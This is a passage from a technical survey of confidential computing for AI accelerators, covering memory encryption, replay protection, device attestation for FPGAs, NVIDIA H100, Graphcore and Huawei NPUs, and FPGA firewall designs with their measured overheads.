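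The 16-byte tag is four times the size of a 4-byte payload. On a 32-bit register interface, sending the ciphertext and tag takes five writes instead of one, and the firewall must hold the value until the last write arrives. Sending the IV as well increases the message to 32 bytes. The firewall also needs two AES operations for the 4 bytes of data, one for the keystream and one for the tag, whereas a 4,096-byte chunk needs 257, or about one for every 16 bytes.

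A shorter tag would help, but it weakens the protection. The 2007 standard permits 4-byte tags on messages of up to 32 bytes if the receiver changes the key before checking more than about 4.2 million of them. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces that the next version of the standard will drop all tags shorter than 12 bytes, so even the shortest tag allowed will be three times the size of the payload.

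*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) presents a firewall for cloud FPGAs called the Shield, which encrypts and authenticates register reads and writes with a small dedicated engine. These registers carry only commands and small amounts of data, and bulk data takes another path.

NVIDIA avoids most encrypted register writes. Its firewall blocks the host from most registers, and the driver in the VM sends commands as messages through shared memory to a control processor on the GPU. Each message has a plaintext header with a sequence number and a tag, followed by the encrypted command and parameters. One tag therefore protects a whole command, which might otherwise need several register writes.

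Designers can also omit encryption where a command is not secret. When an H100 wipes freed memory, the driver signs a batch of wipe commands but leaves them unencrypted. The host cannot alter the commands, but it can see when the GPU wipes memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that a design can go further and let the driver see register values and page tables that contain nothing confidential. Such a design still needs a filter to stop the host from changing them in harmful ways.

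### Data stored outside and read back later

An accelerator may also store data in memory outside its trusted boundary, such as the DDR4 module on an FPGA card. The attacker controls this memory, so the accelerator encrypts each chunk before writing it and checks the chunk's tag when reading it back.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways to tamper with the stored data. An attacker can change a chunk (spoofing), copy a valid chunk and its tag to another address (splicing), or put back an old chunk with its old tag (replay). An ordinary tag detects spoofing, and a tag that also covers the chunk's address detects splicing. Neither detects replay, because the old chunk has the right address and a genuine tag.

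The message counter that protects a stream does not work here, because the accelerator may read chunks in any order and any number of times. Instead, the accelerator needs a separate on-chip version counter for each chunk. It increases the counter each time it writes the chunk and includes the new value in the tag. When it reads the chunk, it checks the tag against the current counter, so an old version fails the check. The counter can also form part of the IV, so rewriting the same address never repeats a keystream.

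The amount of extra data depends on the chunk size. The table shows how much a 16-byte tag per chunk adds to 80 GB of weights.

| Chunk size | Number of chunks | Total size of tags | Extra storage | Data to decrypt for a 64-byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 1.25 billion | 20 GB | 25% | 64 bytes |
| 4,096 bytes | 19.5 million | 312.5 MB | 0.39% | 4,096 bytes |
| 1 MiB | 76,294 | 1.2 MB | 0.0015% | 1 MiB |

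CPUs encrypt their memory in 64-byte blocks because they read it in pieces of that size. Wang and colleagues describe a typical CPU scheme with an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag per block, which adds 25% extra data. Accelerators usually read long runs of data, so larger chunks suit them better, and some designs for neural networks use one counter for an entire layer. But large chunks are wasteful for scattered reads, and changing a few bytes means encrypting the whole chunk again.

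When the CPU and the accelerator use different chunk sizes, data must be encrypted again as it passes between them. Wang and colleagues simulated this for nine language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Re-encryption added 48% to 73% to the time before the first token and 40% to 45% to the time for the rest of the generation. The simulation assumed a delay of 40 cycles for encryption and for tags, so real hardware could give quite different results.

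With 8-byte version counters, the 19.5 million chunks would need 156 MB of on-chip memory, which few chips have available. Weights may not need counters, because the accelerator writes them once and then only reads them. As long as each newly loaded model gets a new key, there is no older version to put back. Zhao and colleagues' design lets developers turn off replay protection for such data and keep counters only for regions that change. For 1 GB of changing data in 4,096-byte chunks, the counters take 2 MB.

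If the counters do not fit on the chip, a Merkle tree can protect the data with a single value stored there. The accelerator leaves the tags in off-chip memory and combines each group of, for example, eight tags into a 16-byte hash. It then combines those hashes in the same way until only one is left, the root, which it keeps on the chip.

For the 80 GB of weights, the tree has nine levels above the tags, and its hashes take up another 45 MB. To check one chunk, the accelerator computes the chunk's tag, fetches the other seven tags in its group, and hashes all eight. It repeats this at each level and compares the final result with the root. An attacker who restores an old chunk would also have to restore every hash above it, including the root, which the attacker cannot change. Each 4 KB read also requires about 1 KB of tags and hashes, and every write has to update all nine levels. Keeping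 the fourth level above the tags on the chip as well would take only 76 KB and reduce the nine rounds to four.

A variant called a Bonsai Merkle tree covers the version counters instead of the tags. The tags bind each chunk to its counter, so the tree is needed only to check that the counters are current. With 8-byte counters, the base of the tree shrinks from 312.5 MB to 156 MB. The Shield supports these trees, but Zhao and colleagues prefer on-chip counters where they fit, because each read then needs only one additional access to outside memory.

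### Package boundary or board boundary

Encrypting an accelerator's memory takes much more work than encrypting its link to the host. A language model's weights cross PCIe once, but the accelerator typically reads them from memory again for each token it generates. Designers therefore have a strong reason to leave some memory in plaintext, and how much they can leave depends on where they draw the trust boundary.

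With a board boundary, the design trusts every component on the card and encrypts only traffic that leaves the card. With a package boundary, it trusts only the chip package, including any high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or stacks of memory chips beside the processor, inside the package. Wang and colleagues consider the physical threat to unencrypted HBM minimal, but they found that 30 of the 51 designs they surveyed were open to physical attacks because encryption was missing somewhere in the system.

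NVIDIA treats the H100's package as the security boundary and leaves the HBM inside it unencrypted. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the performance and cost of TEEs, still counts the unencrypted HBM among the H100's main security problems, and reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid also describe the memory of the Blackwell-based B200 as encrypted. They found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own computation, which suggests that any memory encryption has little effect on speed, but they did not test the protection.

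Whether memory is exposed depends on physical access and also on who controls the logic in front of it. Zhao and colleagues treat HBM on a cloud FPGA as outside the trust boundary because the provider's shell could intercept the traffic to it. Guo and colleagues, whose database also runs on an FPGA with HBM, treat the memory as inside the boundary because they assume a firewall already isolates it.

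In-package memory also hides the addresses that the accelerator uses, which remain visible if only the data is encrypted. Guo and colleagues rely on HBM for this reason.

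## Where the keys come from and how a user verifies the device

The user and the accelerator have to agree on a secret key through the host, which sees every message. They can do this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The user picks a secret number x and sends X = x·G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. The device picks y and sends Y = y·G. Multiplying the point is easy, but recovering x or y from the result is infeasible on today's computers. Both sides then compute the same secret:

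x·Y = y·X = xy·G

The host sees X and Y but cannot compute xy·G from them. However, it can replace Y with its own value, Z = z·G, so that the user shares a secret with the host. The host can then decrypt whatever the user sends, whether it is emulating an accelerator or relaying messages to a real one. The user therefore needs proof that Y came from a genuine device whose firmware will keep the secret.

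### One chain from the chip to the user

Verifying the device starts with a root of trust, which consists of a secret inside the chip and a first program that nobody can change. Manufacturers often store the secret in fuses, on-chip elements that they can program only once. When the chip powers on, the first program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. This process, called secure boot, blocks firmware that the manufacturer never signed, but a signed version may have a flaw that someone discovers later. The device therefore also records a hash of each piece, called a measurement, so the user can find out exactly which version is running.

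The signed attestation report contains these measurements. It should also include a nonce, a random number from the user, so that the host cannot replay an old report. The user checks the signature and the certificates in which the manufacturer vouches for the signing key, and confirms that the measurements match the manufacturer's reference values.

Wang and colleagues examined what happens when a design omits part of this chain. If there is no root of trust, or nobody vouches for that root, an attacker can substitute an emulated device or a malicious bitstream. If there are no stored measurements or reference values, an attacker can bypass secure boot and run code inside the TEE.

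Altered firmware could still report false measurements of itself if it had the right signing key. The four designs below prevent this by deriving keys from both the device's secret and a hash of the firmware. Different firmware gets different keys, so it cannot sign as the original version.

### FPGAs: a private key inside an encrypted bitstream

An FPGA leaves the factory without its firewall, which is part of a design delivered later through the host as a bitstream.

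FPGAs from Intel and Xilinx (now part of AMD) can store an AES key and the hash of a public key. With these, the chip can decrypt its owner's bitstreams and reject any that the owner has not signed. Zhao and colleagues point out that this scheme assumes a single owner who loads the keys in a secure facility. But cloud customers never touch the chip and do not trust one another. The AES key also cannot prove the chip's identity to them, because anyone who could check a message made with that key could also forge one.

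ShEF, the design by Zhao and colleagues, gives the chip a private device key for signing without changing the hardware. The manufacturer burns an AES key into the chip, puts the private device key into the firmware of the chip's security processor, and encrypts that firmware with the AES key. It then publishes the public device key through a certificate authority.

Suppose a hospital rents an FPGA to run a diagnostic accelerator from an outside vendor. The set-up has seven steps:

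1. The vendor adds a Shield, ShEF's firewall, to the design and puts a private key inside it. It encrypts the whole bitstream and distributes it.
2. The FPGA resets and decrypts its security firmware with the AES key. The firmware hashes a small open-source program called the Security Kernel and signs the hash with the device key. From the result it generates an attestation key pair, which it hands to the kernel.
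3. The hospital contacts the vendor's server, which sends the FPGA a nonce and a new public key.
4. The Security Kernel hashes the bitstream, which is still encrypted, and agrees on a session key with the vendor. It returns a signed report containing the nonce, both hashes and the certificate for its attestation key.
5. The vendor checks the signatures, looks up the kernel's hash in a public list and compares the bitstream's hash with its own. If everything matches, it sends the bitstream key, encrypted with the session key.
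6. The kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads the design next to the cloud provider's shell.
7. The hospital creates a data key and encrypts it with the Shield's public key. The host passes the result, called the Load Key, to the Shield, which decrypts it.

A host that emulates the FPGA would receive the encrypted bitstream and the Load Key but could not decrypt either. The private Shield key exists in plaintext only at the vendor and inside FPGAs that have passed the vendor's checks.

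The vendor knows the private key, so it could unwrap the hospital's data key and read the records. It also distributes the same bitstream to every customer, so an attacker who extracted the private key from one FPGA could unwrap the data keys of everyone using that design. A customer who designs its own accelerator does not have to trust an outside vendor.

ShEF also needs the cloud provider's cooperation, because the Security Kernel loads the provider's shell as well as the customer's design. The kernel contains no secrets of its own, so the provider can inspect all of it. After loading the design, the kernel continues to monitor the programming and debug ports for tampering.

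### GPUs: one session and 44 keys

NVIDIA's H100 has its security processors built in, but much of their firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the start-up process from driver code, patents, intercepted messages and a post by an NVIDIA engineer.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its boot ROM checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, starts next. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory where the host could alter it. The FSP therefore copies the first part of that firmware before checking NVIDIA's signature, and that part then copies and checks the rest. The GSP then starts the secure processor, SEC2, though the details of that step are hidden inside the chip.

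The driver in the confidential VM then opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The session produces a master secret, from which both sides derive 44 keys:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| System processor (GSP) | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory-fault report (2) |
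| Secure processor (SEC2) | 6 | Encryption and signing for user programs (2), for kernel drivers (2) and for memory wiping (2) |
| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines, each with separate keys for two directions and for user and kernel software |

SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so all its keys protect traffic from the VM to the GPU.

With one key for everything, the host could take a message that the GPU had encrypted for the VM and send it back to the GPU as if it came from the VM. With separate keys, the returned message fails the GPU's tag check. Separate keys also prevent two paths from accidentally using the same key and initialisation value. But all 44 keys are derived from one master secret, so anyone who steals it from the VM's driver can derive them all.

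Before the user sends any confidential work, a verifier in the VM checks the GPU's identity through a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Anchors the chain at NVIDIA |
| Model | Driver | Links the GPU model to the root |
| Provisioner | Driver | Vouches for individual GPUs |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this GPU by the key in its fuses |
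| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports |

The verifier uses its own root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain for an emulated GPU. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.

The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 measurement records. Each record contains the type of measurement, a size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and the GPU's boot firmware (VBIOS). The verifier uses these identifiers to download files of reference values from NVIDIA and checks the files' signatures through another certificate chain. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values. If any measurement differs, the GPU fails verification. If all match, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

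A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Outsiders cannot easily check for flaws because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces the report. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but the FSP according to a talk by its engineers. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

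The GPU's report also doesn't cover the VM that runs the verifier and holds the keys, so a remote user has to attest the VM separately through the CPU. Wang and colleagues describe a combined process for Intel TDX and the H100 in which the CPU maker's attestation service relays the GPU's evidence. They warn that this could expose the GPU's identifiers and security settings to the service, and recommend either separating the two checks or hiding these details cryptographically.

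### Graphcore's ITX: a secret that the manufacturer never sees

Two designs for purpose-built AI chips do not rely on a trusted host processor. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) presents ITX, an experimental extension to Graphcore's AI chip, the IPU. Its root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the same board, called the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU).

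The designers assumed that attackers might control the factory. The CCU therefore generates its own random secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, even to Graphcore. At each start, it derives three key pairs:

| Key pair | Derived from | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity | Device secret | Graphcore |
| Platform identity | Device secret and hash of the second bootloader | Graphcore at first, the card identity key after an update |
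| Attestation | The above and hash of the firmware that manages the TEE | Platform identity key |

Updating the bootloader changes the platform identity key, and Graphcore cannot calculate the new key because it does not know the secret. The card identity key stays the same, so the card can use it to sign the new platform key and does not need to be certified again. Graphcore separately publishes a certificate for the new bootloader's hash.

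The second bootloader holds the private card identity key, so a malicious bootloader could certify a platform key under another version's hash. The prototype relies on secure boot to prevent such a bootloader from running. Vaswani and colleagues describe, but did not build, a stronger version in which permanent code creates these keys and never releases the private card key.

For each job, the CCU performs the Diffie–Hellman exchange from the start of this section with every party that supplies code or data. It includes its new public value Y in the attestation report, so its signature prevents the host from substituting another value. After checking the report, each party computes a wrapping key w:

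w = KDF(x·Y, a) = KDF(y·X, a)

KDF is a standard function that turns a shared secret into a key. The value *a* combines the public values with the job's manifest, which lists the hash of the program and the keys it needs at each stage. If the host gave the two sides different manifests, the sides would compute different wrapping keys, and the CCU could not unwrap the party's data keys.

Each party uses w to encrypt its data keys and a nonce, and sends the result through the host. The CCU combines the nonces into keys for saved checkpoints and the finished model. These keys are new for each run as long as at least one party chooses its nonce honestly.

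The host's software only relays messages, so the CPU needs no TEE. But users must compile the model in advance on a computer they trust. The prototype's security also depends on protecting the wiring between the CCU and the IPU. An attacker with physical access could read the data keys on that link, or change the measurement of the control microcontroller between the two chips. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU itself. Their prototype also omits the final check of the program's hash against the manifest.

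### Huawei's Ascend-CC: separate keys for the model and the data

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2024) modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), but not the hardware. Huawei burns a root key into the chip's fuses. At start-up, the NPU checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and derives session keys from the root key and the firmware's measurement.

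The model owner and the data owner each perform an authenticated Diffie–Hellman exchange with the NPU. The model owner gets the key K_M and the data owner gets K_D. The NPU stores both keys in its security module. Neither owner can decrypt the other's material, and the host has neither key.

A genuine NPU with the right firmware could still run the wrong model, because the host sends it the list of tasks. Some earlier designs authenticate each command separately, but Wang and colleagues note that this does not stop a host from reordering valid commands. Ascend-CC therefore also attests the sequence of programs that make up the model:

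1. The model owner uses K_M to compute an authentication code over the programs in order, and gives the code to the data owner.
2. The host loads the encrypted model and tells the data owner where each program is in the NPU's memory.
3. The data owner uses K_D to authenticate both the list of addresses and the model owner's code.
4. The NPU closes its memory to the host and checks that the queued tasks point to those addresses in that order.
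5. It decrypts the programs, recomputes the model owner's code and checks it against the data owner's authenticated version. Only then does it decrypt the weights.

If the host swaps two programs or inserts another, one of these checks fails and the NPU stops. The data owner still depends on the model owner to supply the code for the right model.

In Ascend-CC, Dhar and colleagues distrust the cloud provider but assume that it runs the public key infrastructure through which users verify the NPU. If the provider could issue the certificates itself, it could certify an emulated device. Users are safe only if they check for the manufacturer's signature, which the provider cannot forge.

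### Who must be trusted

| | ShEF on an FPGA | NVIDIA H100 | Graphcore ITX | Huawei Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the root secret | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The device itself | Manufacturer |
| Chip manufacturer | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted for the design and certificates | Trusted |
| Processor on the host | Untrusted | Trusted, with the confidential VM and its driver | Untrusted | Untrusted |
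| Model or accelerator developer | Trusted with the data | Trusted if its software runs in the VM | Trusted only for its own inputs, if all parties review the job | Trusted to identify the right model |
| Other trusted parts | Design tools | The CPU maker's attestation | Compiler, and wiring on the prototype board | Certificate system |

All four designs require users to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a false device or sign malicious firmware. They differ most in what they require of the host's processor. Vaswani and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's design needs a CPU TEE that can run a full operating system, because the GPU driver attests the GPU and sets up the secure channel, but existing applications run without changes. ITX does not need a CPU TEE, but Dhar and colleagues object that compiling everything in advance rules out interactive AI software. Their own design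 works with PyTorch, a common AI framework, without requiring users to trust the host.

### How many accelerators support attestation

Few accelerators in the research literature could support any of these schemes. Of the 44 accelerator devices in the designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 had no attestation. Three had complete mechanisms, one each built by Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA. The other seven, six Xilinx FPGAs and a Broadcom GPU, had only basic components that researchers had added.

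The count covers the devices that researchers used, so it is weak evidence of what a customer can rent now. Of the 34 devices without attestation, NVIDIA made 18, and most of those are older than the H100. Google's two entries are simulated early versions of its AI chip, the TPU.

Google has since added attestation to its own service. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened TPU platform that starts with the sixth generation, Trillium. The platform's root of trust is Google's Titan security chip, which holds keys from the factory. A server that passes attestation receives another secret key, and users' devices communicate only with servers that can prove they have it.

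Google checks the attestation evidence against its own internal reference values. Users can see hashes of the application programs in a public ledger, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Until they can, the system protects users from a rogue administrator much better than from Google as a company.

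AMD's progress is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to put Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, into future GPUs. When it launched its MI400 series, AMD (2026) listed secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the security features, but not attestation.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are now part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple extended the service to Google's cloud in June 2026. The servers combine Google's Titan chip with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple and Google also developed open-source host software, so outsiders can inspect its code as well as check its hash.

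## Firewalls built into FPGA designs

On an FPGA, a customer can build the firewall from the same programmable logic as the accelerator, without waiting for a chip maker to add one, and can fit it to a single workload. On a rented FPGA, however, the customer's traffic has to pass through the cloud provider's logic on the same chip.

### The shell as an untrusted operating system

ShEF, by Zhao and colleagues, targets AWS's F1 servers, in which each FPGA has 64 GB of DDR4 memory and a PCIe link to the host. AWS's shell occupies a fixed region of the chip and runs all the time. The customer's design goes into the remaining region by partial reconfiguration, which reprograms one part of an FPGA while the rest keeps working. The shell carries the customer's traffic, provides debugging tools and protects the chip from malicious designs.

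The shell does much the same work as an operating system, but it is harder for a customer to bypass. A program in a CPU's TEE can use special instructions that bypass the operating system. Logic in an FPGA has no such instructions and can connect only to the ports the shell provides. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat every port as untrusted. Their firewall, the Shield, sits between the shell and the accelerator, and data is in plaintext only on the accelerator's side.

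The Shield gives the accelerator the same AXI ports as the shell does, so a developer can connect an existing accelerator without redesigning it. If a design contains several accelerators, each can have its own Shield and its own data key.

The host can still access the card's memory because it must copy the user's encrypted input there by DMA. The Shield allows this access but keeps the key from the host and checks whatever the accelerator reads. A host that overwrites the memory can ruin the job, but it can't pass off false data as genuine if the developer has chosen the right checks.

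### One read and one write

The Shield encrypts and checks register traffic separately from bulk data. Even if the values are encrypted, a register's address can reveal information such as which operation the user requested. The Shield can therefore optionally receive all commands at one common address and read the real address from the encrypted message.

For bulk data, the developer divides the card's memory into regions and assigns each to an "engine set" with its own settings:

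- **Encryption:** The developer chooses 128-bit or 256-bit AES keys and the number of AES engines. Each engine can also have up to 16 copies of an internal lookup table, which makes it faster but larger.
- **Authentication:** The default is HMAC, which computes a tag with a hash function and handles the blocks of a chunk one after another. PMAC uses AES instead and can handle many blocks at once.
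- **Chunk size:** A chunk can be anything from one byte to the whole memory.
- **Buffer:** An optional on-chip buffer holds chunks that the engine set has already decrypted and checked.
- **Replay protection:** The developer can choose on-chip counters, a Merkle tree or nothing.

DNNWeaver, a neural network accelerator on which Zhao and colleagues tested the Shield, shows how these settings work together. It reads weights in long runs but reads and writes intermediate results in small pieces. The weights therefore have 4 KB chunks and no counters, while the intermediate results have 64-byte chunks with counters. A read of 64 bytes of intermediate results has five steps:

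1. The accelerator sends an ordinary AXI read. The Shield looks up the address in its map of regions and passes the request to the right engine set.
2. The engine set looks in its buffer. If the chunk is there, the accelerator receives it immediately and nothing crosses the shell.
3. Otherwise, the engine set requests the encrypted chunk and its 16-byte tag from memory through the shell.
4. It decrypts the chunk and, at the same time, computes a tag from the chunk's number, the ciphertext and the current value of the on-chip counter.
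5. If this tag matches the stored one, the plaintext goes into the buffer and the accelerator receives its data.

A write takes a similar route in the other direction:

1. The accelerator sends the new data, and the Shield again selects the engine set by address.
2. If the chunk isn't in the buffer, the engine set fetches and checks it as for a read, since the accelerator may be changing only part of it. In a region that the accelerator writes once and never reads, the engine set can start from zeros and skip the fetch.
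3. The changed chunk stays in the buffer as plaintext until the engine set needs the space.
4. The engine set then increases the chunk's counter by one, encrypts the chunk, computes a new tag and sends both to memory.

### What the Shield costs

Zhao and colleagues could not install ShEF's start-up process on AWS's machines, so they tested the whole system on a small FPGA board of their own, with a Bitcoin-mining accelerator. The board took 5.1 seconds to go from power-on to a loaded bitstream. On AWS F1, they tested only the Shield and assumed that start-up and attestation had already succeeded.

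On AWS F1, ShEF's Shield can be used to measure overhead, but it does not protect a customer from AWS. In the instructions for their published code, Zhao and colleagues explain that secure boot and attestation are not available on cloud FPGAs, because someone has to program permanent keys into the chip. The instructions also require the customer to send AWS a nearly finished design, from which AWS produces the final bitstream. That design contains the Shield's private key, so AWS receives the key even though ShEF is meant to exclude the provider.

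The slowdown depended on how each of the five test accelerators used memory. The table gives each accelerator's running time with a Shield relative to its time without one, across several AES settings, and the share of the FPGA's LUTs that the largest Shield used.

| Accelerator | Memory use | Running time | LUTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolution layer of a neural network | Long runs, in batches | 1.20–1.35× | 11% |
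| Digit recognition | Long runs, no batches | 1.85–3.15× | 3.3% |
| Image transformation | Scattered 64-byte reads | 1.41–2.22× | 11% |
| DNNWeaver running LeNet | Weights in long runs, intermediate results in small pieces | 3.20–3.83×, or 2.31× with PMAC | 7.1% |
| Bitcoin mining | Registers only | About 1× | 1.4% |

Bitcoin mining does a lot of computation on very little data, so encryption hardly affects it. DNNWeaver is the closest of the five to a complete AI workload and had the largest slowdown. It spent much of its time waiting for HMAC to process 4 KB chunks of weights. Replacing the HMAC engine with four PMAC engines removed part of the delay. Zhao and colleagues summarise their overheads as 0 to 122%, but DNNWeaver's lowest was 131%. LeNet is also very small, and nobody has published a test of the Shield with a large language model, which would put far more weight traffic through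 it.

A storage application shows most clearly what tuning can achieve. It serves encrypted files over a network, and Zhao and colleagues adjusted its Shield step by step:

| AES and authentication engines per engine set | Overhead |
|---|---|
| 4 AES engines with 4 table copies each, HMAC | 298% |
| 4 AES engines with 16 table copies each, HMAC | 297% |
| 4 AES engines with 16 table copies each, PMAC | 59% |
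| 8 AES engines with 16 table copies each, PMAC | 20% |
| 16 AES engines with 16 table copies each, PMAC | 20% |

Faster encryption brought no speedup until the designers replaced HMAC, the bottleneck, and the last doubling of engines wasted logic. The version with eight engines used 5.0% of the chip's LUTs. These figures compare settings of the same Shield and are good evidence that a badly matched firewall is slow. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test one fixed, well-chosen Shield on all their accelerators, so the advantage of tailoring over a sensible standard design is unknown.

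Cryptography takes up most of the logic. In an engine set with one fast AES engine and one HMAC engine, those two engines use 86% of the set's 7,892 LUTs. The convolution layer used 12 such sets.

### Designs that rely on the host's processor

Unlike ShEF, most comparable designs start from a TEE on the host, usually Intel SGX, whose protected areas are called enclaves.

*TrustOre* (Oh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) uses the FPGA to protect the processor's data, rather than the reverse. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory, but an attacker can still learn secrets from the pattern of its memory accesses. TrustOre moves the sensitive data into a storage service on the FPGA, where the host can't observe which item the enclave reads, and connects the enclave to the FPGA through a verified secure channel. It runs on an unmodified Intel product that combines a CPU and an FPGA. The FPGA does one fixed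 job, so application developers don't have to design any security logic, but TrustOre doesn't help someone who wants to run a neural network on the FPGA.

*SGX-FPGA* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) extends the enclave to accelerators with a controller in an enclave on the host and a "secure monitor" on the FPGA. The controller encrypts data before it leaves the enclave. The monitor, which is the only way to reach the accelerator, decrypts the data and passes it on. The FPGA proves its identity with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences between chips.

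Set-up with remote attestation took 1.64 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for SGX alone. After that, each kilobyte of data added about 0.06 milliseconds. With the largest inputs, a small neural network took 16% longer (183 milliseconds instead of 158), while a clustering program that does little computation per byte took more than twice as long. The monitor used 169,664 LUTs. Xia and colleagues put this at 24.48% of the chip, but their figures for the PUF imply that the true share is about 39%.

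*Salus* (Zou, Li et al., 2024) objects that the PUF ties the design to one board, because the developer has to record that board's responses in advance, but a cloud customer gets whichever board is free. The paper also points out that SGX-FPGA's attestation report reaches the user before anyone has verified the FPGA.

In Salus, an enclave on the host inserts a fresh random key into the finished bitstream just before loading it. A small "secure manager" logic block beside the accelerator then proves that it holds this key. The key changes with every deployment, so an attacker who extracts one cannot use it against other customers. In ShEF, by contrast, everyone who uses a vendor's design depends on the same private key.

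The secure manager also encrypts register traffic and numbers each message. Bulk data travels over a separate, unprotected path, so the accelerator's developer has to add encryption there. Zou and colleagues expect the FPGA's manufacturer to supply the secure manager as a ready-made block. The secure manager used 27,667 LUTs, or 8% of the customer's region on their card. Start-up took 18.8 seconds, and inserting the key took nearly three-quarters of that time.

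In tests by Zou and colleagues, accelerators ran at most 1.05 times as long with protection as without. This figure isn't directly comparable with ShEF's 3.83 because the two measure different levels of protection. In their machine-learning tests, Zou and colleagues encrypted only the incoming data and left the model's weights and outputs in plaintext. They also used AES in counter mode, which has no tags and so does not reveal tampering. In ShEF, DNNWeaver's Shield encrypted and authenticated everything in memory, and computing the tags was the main source of delay. Keeping the weights secret is likely to bring the slowdown closer to ShEF's.

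*AccShield* (2023), an IBM design for machine-learning accelerators in the cloud, likewise extends a TEE to the accelerator. Its proof of concept uses an FPGA board. It is also meant for accelerators that several customers share, and its experiments compare ways of encrypting the link. According to the survey *Trusted Execution in SoC-FPGAs* (Perkins, Macht and colleagues, 2025), AccShield lets several accelerators share one virtual memory securely. That would suit a model too large for one device, a case the other designs here do not address.

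| | Where the FPGA traffic is checked | TEE on the host | Who provides the security logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustOre | At a storage service on the FPGA | Required | Ready-made service |
| SGX-FPGA | In a monitor in front of the accelerator | Required | Ready-made monitor and PUF |
| ShEF | In the Shield, between shell and accelerator | Not required | Open-source parts that the developer configures |
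| Salus | In the secure manager for registers; in the accelerator for bulk data | Required | Manufacturer for registers, developer for bulk data |

All of these designs keep secrets in the FPGA's logic, and the shell may be able to read that logic. The internal port through which a shell loads a customer's design can also read the design back in plaintext. Zou and colleagues consider this weakness unavoidable on existing chips for FPGA TEEs, including ShEF and their own. Encrypting the bitstream doesn't help, because the chip decrypts it before the port reads the design back. They propose that manufacturers release a version of the port that can only load designs. Until then, a hostile shell could copy the Shield's private key without breaking any encryption.

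### Chips with both an Arm processor and an FPGA

Embedded devices often use a single chip that contains an Arm processor and an FPGA. These chips have no provider's shell, and requests from the processor can carry a label that identifies the software that sent them. Arm's TrustZone divides that software into a small secure world and a normal world, which runs the main operating system. AXI carries the label in its protection signals, AWPROT for writes and ARPROT for reads.

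*Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses these labels as a firewall. If a designer marks a block in the FPGA as secure, only software in the secure world can reach it; otherwise both worlds can. A remote customer can also load new blocks while the chip is running, after trusted software has checked each block's integrity. *T-Edge* (2024) similarly uses a security controller in TrustZone to supervise the loading of FPGA designs and all communication between the processor and the FPGA.

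Checking a label takes far less logic than decrypting a message, but the label only identifies which world a request came from. If an attacker takes over the secure world, all of its requests carry the right label. An FPGA block that sends requests also sets their labels, so a malicious block could label its requests as secure unless the wiring around it overrides the label. Wang, Chang and colleagues assume that customers' blocks handle both signals correctly.

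In *BYOTEE*, Armanuzzaman and Zhao (2022) distrust all the software on the Arm processor, including the secure world. They build small computers in the FPGA, each with its own simple processor, on-chip memory and connections to devices. The Arm processor can't read this on-chip memory because no wires connect them. The two sides communicate through a shared area of main memory, and the developer has to specify any other connection.

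The drawback is size. Each of these computers took up between 2,232 and 6,778 of the 14,400 LUTs on a chip that costs about $130, and the largest used 45.5 of the chip's roughly 50 memory blocks. That much memory is enough for a music player with copy protection, one of the four example applications, but not for the weights of a language model.

### Approving a whole job

All the firewalls so far check one message or access at a time. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) shows what can go wrong even if every message is genuine.

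An accelerator for matrix multiplication receives each job as 12 register writes. These set the addresses of the input, weights and output, then the matrix sizes and some control settings, and finally start the job. Suppose the user has approved two jobs, one with small matrices and one with large ones, and a hostile host sends the addresses from the small job with the sizes from the large one. Each write has a valid tag, but the accelerator writes past the end of the small job's output buffer.

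El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs, switching from one job to the other at each of 11 possible points. When each write had its own tag, the accelerator ran an unapproved combination in 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts. In the other 3,000, the combination happened to match an approved job. A counter that only had to increase made no difference, because the host could skip numbers. A counter that allowed no gaps stopped the accelerator from starting, although the first few writes had already reached the registers.

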